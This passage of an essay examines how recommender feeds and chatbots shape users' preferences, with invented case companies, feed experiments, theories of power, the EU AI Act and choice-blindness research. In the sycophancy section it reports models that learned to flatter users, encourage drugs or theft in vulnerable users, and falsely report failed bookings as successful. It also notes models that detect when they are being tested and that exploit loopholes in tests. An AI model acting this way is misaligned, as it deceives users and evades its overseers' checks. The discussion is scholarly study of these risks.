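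Now suppose a dispute at the cannery would have given Marta the same interest in union clips from the sixth round, even without the app. B is worth 5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.0 by the tastes she would have had. The penalty is only 1.6, so B beats A. The reference has changed, but the clips and her clicks are the same as before.

Any choice of reference point depends on a judgment about which changes are acceptable. If the reference point is a person's original tastes, every change is suspect, including those that come from learning something. If it is the tastes she would have developed without the app, every other influence on her counts as natural, including, in the port, forty years of the cannery's newspaper. Random recommendations are no more neutral, because they depend on what is in the collection. If most clips about unions are hostile, a random selection will be mostly hostile too.

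In 2024 Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals that designers might set.

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the user's taste at each moment | It pays to give people tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by the user's final taste | Any influence is acceptable if the user ends up pleased |
| Satisfaction by the user's original taste | People cannot change their minds |
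| Satisfaction by the tastes the user would have had without the system | The system cannot help people improve on those tastes |
| Current satisfaction, provided tastes develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction with the next item only | Clickbait, and less useful systems |
| Satisfaction by one taste that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it |
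| Improvements that every possible version of the user prefers to having no system | There may be none |

One example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he became a believer. A system that serves the preferences he starts with leaves them unchanged. But if Bob is already a believer when the system starts, the same rule keeps him one and pulls him back if he begins to have doubts. The mathematics does not determine whether the system should follow the preferences Bob has as a believer or those he has as a non-believer. The same numbers could also represent a man who was glad someone had made him practise the piano.

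People may also have no settled taste to use as a baseline. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that people often work out what they want while choosing, and that how a researcher asks about a preference can change it. They propose that designers govern how preferences develop instead of trying to satisfy fixed ones. Among other things, they say people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on good information. This is more sensible than freezing people's tastes, but it still involves judging which changes are good.

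### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Simulations cannot show how much real feeds change people. The first large experiments were a collaboration between academics and Meta on its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. After three months, their political attitudes and knowledge had not changed significantly. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarisation. In a commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia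 (2023) wrote that the results showed the limits of trying to depolarise people by adjusting their feeds.

But these users had already spent years with the algorithm. If it had changed them early on, switching it off for three months might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so for them the algorithm was a new influence.

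| Difference compared with people who kept their old feed, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

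Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effects. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

The accounts people follow plausibly explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists and kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was off. Among a smaller group who shared their feeds, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. In the model's terms, a(t) had changed something that carried over into later rounds.

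This is the best evidence so far that a feed in everyday use can change political opinions, but it has limits. Most people keep X's default feed, and those who had chosen the chronological one may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers could not measure. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry. The opinion shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

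The experiment also does not show that the algorithm moved opinions in order to earn more clicks later. The algorithm favoured posts that were already popular, with an average of 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, which could be because they tend to get more likes. Elon Musk's ownership of X is another possible cause, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, six years before he bought the company.

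Researchers have also tried replacing a platform's ranking with their own. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 American users a browser extension that could rearrange their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. For six months around the 2024 election, it applied one of five alternative rankings to most of them, such as one that favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. This is a small change, but it equals about two and a half years of the gap's recent growth. The alternative rankings did not affect well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

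Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce active use. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the effect might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed. The researchers also chose a baseline by treating warmer feelings between the parties as an improvement. Most people would probably agree, though an activist who thinks the other party is dangerous might not.

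### Flattery and targeted manipulation

During post-training, developers reward chatbots for replies that people prefer, much as feeds are optimized for clicks. People often prefer replies that agree with them. A reply can win approval by being right or by telling users what they want to hear, and a thumbs-up looks the same in either case. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

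Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, further trained Llama 3, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also told customers that a booking had succeeded when the booking software had returned an error, because customers gave bad ratings when told about errors.

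In a more realistic version, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to detect these hints and encouraged harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sound advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy often found nothing unusual either. Using another model to filter out bad conversations during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

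Language models played the users, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward such advice. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the manipulation did not depend on planning far ahead. Much of the manipulation catered to wishes users already had. The clearest exception involved users who were undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead.

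The public saw a milder version of the problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Newer evidence suggests that approval is not the main source of ordinary flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. After learning from example replies, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on people's preferences. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of social flattery, for instance, OLMo 3 went from 53% to 84% after learning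 from examples, and then to 88% after preference training.

These results place much of the responsibility on the developers who choose the examples rather than on users' tastes. They do not contradict Williams and colleagues, because the three models learned from fixed collections of preferences, not from live ratings by their own users. Developers also often use other models' replies as examples, so some of the flattery may come from earlier models trained on approval.

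The training stage at which sycophancy appears also depends on how researchers measure it. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes up how strongly the objection pushes the model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training mainly affects firmness. Agreement is not always sycophantic, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore labels each user's claim by how valid it is, how much is at stake and how open the question is before judging whether a model should have agreed.

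Current models flatter a good deal by any of these measures. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a comparison of 11 models with human advisers, in which the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often on average. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with whichever party the user claimed to be.

Flattery can also change the people who receive it. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme, increased their overconfidence and encouraged dependence on the model. These changes may make people even readier to reward agreement, though the experiments did not follow users through repeated rounds of training.

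Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on average preferences serves almost nobody well, and that models should keep adapting to each person's ratings, corrections and engagement. She accepts that this could manipulate people or fix their values in place, but thinks safety limits common to all users would make the risk manageable. Such limits could stop a model from encouraging someone to take drugs, but they would help Marta less if she told a chatbot she was proud of working nights, gave it a thumbs-up for agreeing, and got warmer agreement each time she repeated it.

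## Whether unintended shaping is an exercise of power

Nobody at the video company set out to change Marta's opinion of unions, but her opinion changed and the company got more clicks. Some theorists would say the company exercised power over her. Others would call the change a side effect, luck for the company, or a fault in how such companies make money.

Three invented companies illustrate the differences. Each runs a chatbot that port packers use every day. Plover's chatbot tends to agree with people, and after some months its users are keener on night shifts. People on night shifts chat more, so Plover earns more. Plover has never checked whether its chatbot changes what users want. Heron's chatbot has the same effect, but Heron's analysts discovered it by comparing users with people on a waiting list, and the managers left the chatbot as it was. Gannet's chatbot gradually makes people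 prefer to eat alone. They become lonelier but chat no more than before, and neither Gannet nor anyone else gains. Gannet's managers read a report about this and did nothing.

### Effects that someone intended

The philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power in 1938 as "the production of intended effects". The American sociologist Dennis Wrong also tied power to intended effects, and required the powerful to foresee them. Both definitions exclude effects that people have on one another by accident. For example, a popular neighbour who takes up cycling may start a fashion without having power over anyone. By this standard, neither Plover nor Gannet exercised power over its users' wants, because neither was trying to change them.

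Heron is a harder case, because foreseeing an effect is different from intending it. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt but does not drill in order to hurt. If Heron's managers kept the chatbot because keener night workers chat more, they intended the change in users' wants. If they kept it because a redesign would have been expensive, the change was a side effect they tolerated. The packers' lives would be the same either way, and an outsider would need the minutes of the meeting to tell which reason the managers had.

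Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, thinks people can exercise power through effects they don't intend, but only if they welcome those effects. In one of his examples, a film mogul uses his control over careers to coerce women into sex. As a result, women on set start deferring to his artistic judgement, and years later he goes to prison. He intended neither result. Abizadeh counts the deference as an exercise of the mogul's power because the mogul wanted women to be subservient, and that wish helps explain his crimes. Abizadeh doesn't count the imprisonment, which the mogul caused but did not welcome.

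On this view, Heron probably exercised power even if it never planned the shift, because it welcomed the shift and kept the chatbot partly for that reason. Gannet did not, since it gains nothing from having lonely customers. That seems right as a description of power, but Gannet could still be to blame, as people often are for harm they did not want.

### What a company could have found out

In 1974 Lukes argued that people can exercise power without being aware of it. They may not know their real motives, how others interpret their actions, or the consequences of those actions. He thought only ignorance of the consequences posed a special problem, and he resolved it by asking whether the person could have found out.

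He argued that a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises a power of life and death over the public even if its scientists and managers do not know about the danger, because they could have taken steps to find out. But he held that cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone suspected that smoking might be harmful, because they had no way of knowing.

Requiring that unintended consequences be foreseeable to count as power makes sense for assigning blame, but it is an odd way to measure power. Cigarettes were just as deadly before 1950, when British and American researchers published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. If power is a capacity, as Lukes later held, it is strange for a company to gain it because that evidence was published. Lukes nevertheless kept the requirement in 2005.

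He has a reasonable defence. He thinks people have power only when they could have acted otherwise, and a company that cannot know about an effect cannot decide whether to produce it. After 1950, the cigarette makers could choose whether to go on selling something they had good reason to think caused cancer. But they could always have stopped selling cigarettes, so they gained a reason to stop rather than the ability to do so.

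Lukes sets the condition mainly because he thinks that saying who has power is a way of saying who is responsible. On his view, Plover is like the drug company if Plover could reasonably have studied its users. Gannet also exercised power if eating alone is against its users' interests, because Lukes's 1974 definition does not require the powerful to gain anything.

### Gaining without doing anything

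Plover's chatbot also helps the cannery, which now has more willing night workers and did nothing to get them. The political philosopher Brian Barry would call this luck. He defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try, so

chance of success when trying = luck + decisiveness

Suppose the council would approve the cannery's night shifts with a probability of 0.80 without lobbying and 0.85 with it. The cannery's luck is 0.80 and its decisiveness only 0.05. A researcher who counted its victories would think it very powerful, although its lobbying adds little. Barry measured power by how much opposition someone could overcome.

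Dowding, in *Rational Choice and Political Power*, extends this idea to whole groups. Some groups are systematically lucky, meaning that the way society is organised gets them what they want without their having to act. For example, politicians with an election approaching avoid policies that would damage the economy, so business owners often get protection without asking for it. Dowding also warns against a "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, someone else must be keeping them that way.

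In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) reply that luck cannot explain a result that keeps favouring the same people. If someone kept winning the lottery, for example, people would suspect a cause other than luck. They point out that business owners have less power in Scandinavia than elsewhere because of political choices, which they think the word "luck" hides. Abizadeh adds the example of a mafia godfather whose men carry out his wishes without being told. Few people would call him merely lucky, even though he gets what he wants without acting.

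Dowding's test for such cases is to see what happens when someone challenges the group's interests. The group can respond if it has power, but not if it is only lucky. The godfather could respond, and so could US Steel in Gary. If a regulator made Plover's chatbot less agreeable, Plover would lose money without knowing why, so its earlier gain was luck. Heron would know exactly what to restore, so it has power as well as luck. Gannet does not even have luck, since it gets nothing it wants. The test is better than the label "luck", which suggests that nobody could have arranged things differently.

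### When no one in particular is responsible

The political theorist Clarissa Hayward thinks that power can also lie in social structures, such as laws, norms and the way cities are divided. She debates this with Lukes in *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2012). The title comes from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a farmer facing eviction looks for the person responsible. The tractor driver blames the bank, says the bank has orders from the East, and concludes that there may be nobody to shoot.

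Hayward's main example is American housing. From the 1930s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages for white families on condition that they bought in racially exclusive areas. Until the early 1960s, fewer than 2% of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. Lukes and Hayward agree that the officials who ran the scheme exercised power. But the scheme also gave white homeowners new interests in property values and exclusive neighbourhoods. After federal agencies stopped discriminating in this way, people who pursued those interests still kept poor and black families out. Lukes would call this later exclusion structure rather than power, but Hayward calls it power because people created the constraints and could remove them.

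This example shows policy shaping what people want long after anyone intended it to. Chatbot companies could have a similar effect. Suppose packers abandon any chatbot that argues with them, and every company earns money when people use its chatbot. A company that made its chatbot less agreeable would lose customers to its rivals, so replacing Heron's managers might change nothing. Hayward would examine how the companies make money, whoever runs them.

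Lukes fears that talk of structures gives powerful people an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal officials blamed constitutional limits for their slow response, and a magazine cover called the disaster a "system failure". Meanwhile, a sheriff in Michigan ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending help. Hayward answers that talking only about individuals also provides an excuse, because everyone who helps to sustain a harmful arrangement can say that no bad person caused it.

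Both writers accept that people can have a political responsibility to help change harmful arrangements even when they are not at fault. Lukes even says that officials who could help to remedy a problem they did not cause are "responsible and thus powerful". This seems backwards, since their power to help is what makes them responsible. *Re-structuring Power* (Bates, 2010) criticises both writers for not fully showing how power works through structures and people together.

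### Whether a chatbot could have power itself

In the preface that Circus Bazaar published in 2025, Lukes attributes power to people, individually or in groups, and not to machines or algorithms. One reason is that we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power advances their interests. He also draws on an argument by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and two colleagues that large AI models are a cultural technology, like libraries or newspapers, which reorganises what people have already produced. According to Lukes, these models have no conception of truth and falsity, do not revise their picture of the world when new evidence arrives, do not develop new goals and act on them, and cannot distinguish what is immoral from what merely breaks custom.

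Some of this describes AI agents poorly. Agents are models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as web browsers. An agent repairing a program runs it, reads the error message, forms a new hypothesis about the cause and tries again, so it revises its picture of the world within that task. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, which takes more than summarising old texts. They also report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, pursuing a score in ways their developers did not want. Lukes's view is better supported on final goals, because people still set most of these through training and instructions.

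The requirement of moral judgement is too strong, because a dictator who thought cruelty was only bad manners would still have power over his subjects. The assumption about interests does not separate people from machines either. It is unclear whether a model has interests, but Gannet's managers certainly do, and their chatbot's effect does not advance those interests.

Responsibility is the best of Lukes's reasons. Nobody can fine a chatbot or call it before a parliamentary committee, and if Heron could blame its chatbot, the company would have the kind of excuse that officials had after Katrina. This reason holds however capable AI agents are. But suppose an agent spent months changing what its users wanted, in a way its developer could not have foreseen. Lukes would have to say that nobody exercised power over them. It seems more natural to say that the agent had power and that the developer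 should answer for it, much as the owner of a dangerous dog may have to pay for an unexpected bite.

### Words and responsibility

The table shows how each view classifies the change in users' wants.

| View | Plover, which never checked | Heron, which measured the change and kept it | Gannet, whose change benefits nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Wrong | Not power | Power only if the change was part of the plan | Not power |
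| Lukes in 1974 | Power if it could have found out | Power if the change harms users | Power if the change harms users |
| Abizadeh | Unclear, as it has no attitude to a change it does not know about | Power | Not power |
| Dowding | Luck | Luck, and power if it could restore the change | Neither |
| Hayward | Power in the way companies make money | The same | Doubtful, as she is concerned with unequal constraints |
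| Lukes in 2025 | Any power is the company's, not the chatbot's | The same | Doubtful, as he assumes that power advances its holder's interests |

We can find out which disagreements are only about words by describing the companies without the word "power". Russell and Lukes could then agree that Plover changed what packers wanted, did not mean to, and could have checked. Russell could also blame Plover for not checking, as a court might blame a driver who never had his brakes inspected. Their disagreement about Plover is therefore mostly about words. Much of the disagreement between Dowding and Abizadeh about people who gain without acting is also about words, although whether those people could respond to a challenge is a question of fact.

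The remaining disagreements are about responsibility: how much checking a company owes its users, whether it is worse to know about a harmful change and keep it than never to look, and who should repair an arrangement that nobody caused alone. Hayward and Lukes are closer on these questions than their definitions suggest. They differ mainly about which way of talking about power gives more people an excuse, and both support their answers with examples rather than systematic evidence.

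How researchers define power still affects what they study. Someone who defines it by intention has no reason to study Plover, and so may never discover that its users have changed.

### What developers' tests could reveal

For Lukes, whether Plover exercised power depends on what it could have found out. A company can look for a change in wants by giving the chatbot to some people, delaying it for others and surveying both groups later. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

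n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the size of the change in standard deviations. The other numbers allow for the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and 20% risk of missing a real change. Detecting a change of 0.1 requires about 1,570 people in each group, and detecting a change of 0.02 requires about 39,200. A company with millions of users could detect either, but a start-up with 4,000 users could detect only the larger one. Failing to detect the smaller change may therefore be excusable for a small company but not for a large one.

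Some effects are hard to find even for large companies. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. If such a model changed only those users' wants, by 0.5 standard deviations, the average change across all users would be 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 157,000 people in each group. A company that knew which users to examine would need only 63 in each group. Published research therefore changes what companies can be expected to know, as the studies of smoking did in 1950.

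Developers can no longer say that nobody has thought of the danger, because Google DeepMind has tested whether its own model can manipulate people, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. But a good result on a manipulation test like Google DeepMind's would be a weak excuse for Plover, since Google DeepMind gave its model a hidden goal and Plover's chatbot changed people over months without one.

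Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. A careful company could therefore miss an effect that its model did not show during testing. But since this problem is now public, the company has a reason to study its users after release.

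A rule that blamed companies only for effects they knew about would discourage such studies. Heron, for example, would have been safer from blame if it had never hired analysts. Under Lukes's test, failing to study its effects does not protect Plover from blame.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act is closer to Lukes than to Russell. Article 5(1)(a), quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect of materially ..." people's behaviour. A company can therefore break the rule without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour.

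The ban applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. To show that people would not otherwise have taken the decision, regulators must establish what they would have done without the system, and will have the same difficulty as Crenson did.

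Intention still matters somewhat. The word "purposefully" applies to the techniques, so a company can argue that its chatbot had a bad effect but used no manipulative technique. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that a company need not have intended significant harm, but that an intention to distort behaviour may be hard to assume when the cause lies outside the AI system and the company could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled it. Lukes allowed the early cigarette makers a similar excuse.

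Official guidance brings the law even closer to Lukes's drug company. Under the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, companies that supply AI systems should guard against reasonably foreseeable manipulation, as far as the measures are feasible and proportionate. For example, the supplier of a general-purpose chatbot that may itself use manipulative techniques should take precautions before release, such as safer design, technical safeguards and more control for users. The guidelines also let developers experiment with manipulative techniques during research, but this exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

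The ban took effect in February 2025, and the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Amendments approved that June kept the ban on manipulation and added a ban, which applies from December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* now lists nine prohibited practices.

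Of the three invented companies, Heron would be in the most danger, because it knew about the effect and kept it. Plover could not escape just by saying it meant no harm, and the fact that nobody gained would not help Gannet. But all three could argue that agreeing with users, or making them prefer to eat alone, is not a manipulative technique, or that the harm is not significant.

A neighbouring rule, Article 5(1)(b), might apply if a chatbot pushed packers in debt to work more nights. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* that the rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again with the objective or effect of distorting their behaviour.

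Both rules concern distorted behaviour, whereas the third dimension of power works by shaping what people want. Suppose a chatbot has gradually led a packer to love night work, and she asks for more shifts knowing the illness figures. Her decision may still be well informed, so the ban on manipulation would probably not protect her.

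## Telling AI-shaped preferences from authentic ones

Marta has used Plover's chatbot most days for a year. She once took night shifts only when the cannery needed her, and now she wants to work nights permanently. She has seen the illness figures, and her reasons are sensible: the pay is better, the plant is quiet, and she likes walking home at sunrise. But the chatbot makes its users keener on night work, so her wish may have come partly from using it.

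That alone can't make the wish inauthentic, because every preference has causes. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people's values depend on how secure life was when they were young, that teenagers care unusually strongly about their peers' approval, and that people often like an option more once they have chosen it. Schools deliberately teach children to value fairness. If outside influence were enough to make a preference inauthentic, nobody would have an authentic one. Marta's dread of strikes, which she got from her father, would be no more her own than her liking for nights. A useful test has to distinguish between kinds of influence, or depend on what the person thinks of the resulting preference.

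### Four tests

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. For example, one addict wishes he did not want the drug he takes, while another is glad to want it. Frankfurt thought a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it, which roughly means she wants it to be the desire she acts on. By this test, Marta's liking for nights is her own if she is happy to have it. A man who scrolls through videos at 3 a.m. while wishing he wanted to sleep is, by the same test, acting on a desire that is not his own.

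The test misses influence that also shapes how people feel about their wants. If the chatbot keeps telling Marta that night workers are tough and dependable, it may give her the pride along with the wish. Asking whether she also wants to be proud doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot may have shaped that want too. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, since he held that how people come to identify with a desire makes no difference to whether they act freely. On his view, even wants shaped this thoroughly would count as authentic.

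John Christman, another American philosopher, therefore looked at a desire's history. In 1991 he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, uninhibited and free of self-deception. Marta could read a year of her own conversations and see that the chatbot praised night work whenever she mentioned it. Her preference for night work passes Christman's test if she does not object to that influence, but not if it appalls her.

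This test works better for AI than for most influences, because chatbots leave transcripts that people can review. But people can object to how they acquired a preference and still hold it. A violinist may hate the way her father bullied her into practising and still love music. Marta might also have no objection only because a year of the chatbot agreeing with her has convinced her that it is on her side. Christman could reply that the agreement has inhibited her reflection, but then someone has to decide how much agreement is enough to do that.

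*In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), by the British philosopher Bernard Williams, argues that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that power produced the acceptance. Under this principle, Plover could not cite its users' approval as proof that its influence is harmless, though we would have to extend the principle beyond coercion to cover a chatbot that anyone can close. Williams saw that it is hard to decide when power has produced acceptance, since most governments teach children to respect them and some deserve that respect. And if we disregard Marta's approval, we still need other evidence to tell whether the wish is hers.

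Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges an AI system's statements by their effect on people's beliefs and choices. A person is in "semi-ideal" conditions for a choice when she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to it and has had enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choice away from the one she would endorse in those conditions, and deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs away from the ones she would hold in them. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 60% chance that permanent night shifts would damage her health, and would say 70% in semi-ideal conditions. A chatbot that lowers her estimate to 40% deceives her, and so does one that raises it to 95%, because she ends up 25 points from her semi-ideal estimate instead of 10.

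This test has practical advantages. Researchers can apply it without establishing whether a chatbot has intentions, and a statement can fail it without being false. Marta doesn't have to know everything or even reason well, unlike the fully informed selves of philosophical theory, so researchers can come close to creating the conditions the test requires.

But Tarsney's test judges outcomes, not methods, so a chatbot would not count as manipulating Marta if it frightened her into a choice she would endorse. The test also relies on her values, which a year of agreement may have changed, and more information would not necessarily change them back. A researcher could consult a similar packer who never used the chatbot, but would then have to defend that baseline, as designers of recommender systems do.

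### How well people know their own opinions

Apart from Williams's principle, these tests depend on what people say about themselves. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested how reliable that is by using a conjuring trick to secretly reverse two of each person's answers on a paper survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

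During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly changed 113 voters' survey answers. While the voters marked how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the left and right coalitions, an experimenter filled in a copy of the form with answers that favoured the other side, then stuck it over theirs. When asked to explain altered answers, the voters corrected only 22% of them. About 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp. One in ten then switched coalitions, and another 19% went from a clear preference to being undecided. Voters who described themselves as politically engaged or certain were no better at noticing the changes. The study's best-known figure, that 48% were willing to consider switching, is less impressive because it includes people who were undecided from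 the start.

The changes can outlast the session. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had a tablet reverse two political answers for each of 140 people, who accepted about half of the reversals. A week later, people were on the opposite side from their original answer for 41% of the reversals they had accepted, compared with 12% of the answers the tablet had left alone. That comparison exaggerates the effect because people mostly accepted reversals on subjects they had been less sure about. The tablet selected answers to alter at random, so comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer. By that measure, opinions moved about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and about 5 points after a week.

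Among people who accepted a reversed version of their own answer, those who had to give reasons for it initially moved about 10 points further toward it than those who only confirmed it. Marta's sensible reasons are therefore weak evidence of why she came to want nights. Giving them may even have strengthened the wish, and a chatbot that asks what she likes about nights prompts her to give more.

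Introspection still has some value. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested the same manipulation in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change, so some part of the original opinion seems to have survived. In Sweden, about half of the voters who resisted the altered score mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. People seem easier to mislead about a specific policy, such as a petrol tax, than about their identity. *Depolarizing American voters* used false feedback to make people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but it claims only that the effect held "at least momentarily".

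### Writing assistants that take sides

A biased writing assistant works a little like the altered survey, because it offers people words that they then present as their own. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that was secretly instructed to argue for one side and suggested how to continue whenever they paused. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. The researchers chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, so an ordinary assistant would probably have less effect.

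In March 2026 a Cornell University team that included Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman published two larger experiments, with more than 2,500 participants. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons among the topics. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They moved more than when people read a fixed text. They also moved among people who accepted none of the suggested text, so copying the assistant's words can't fully explain the change.

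Participants mostly did not think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed, according to Scientific American. The team warned some people beforehand that the AI would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been, but Naaman said that "nothing helped".

Telling people how they were influenced doesn't reliably show which of their preferences are authentic. Someone who keeps an opinion after learning that an assistant was biased may endorse it, or she may not know how much her opinion changed and so be unable to correct for it. A general warning about bias doesn't help her tell which is true.

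More specific information may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI system. In one of its experiments, some participants learned what percentage of the system's recommendations were wrong. People can check a suspect recommendation when answers are right or wrong, but they can't check an opinion about the death penalty that way. The on-screen warnings that worked against a manipulative chatbot were also specific.

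Labels that say only that an AI wrote a message do little to reduce its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far their views moved. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes several studies in which people thought less of an argument or its source when they knew an AI had written it. Both findings can hold because people can think less of a message and still be influenced by it. Similarly, in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a deepfake video of a man influenced people's judgments of whether he was guilty of a crime, even after a warning.

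Tarsney proposes that AI-generated text should go beyond a label and identify the exact version of the model, the prompt behind it and the full, unedited output. This would expose a company that had told its chatbot to praise night work, but it would reveal less about Plover, which gave no such instruction.

### What regret can reveal

People sometimes disown a choice later without any researcher asking them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a chatbot left people with false beliefs, value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or actions that did not fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm, for example by counting conversations in which users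 handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude.

The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

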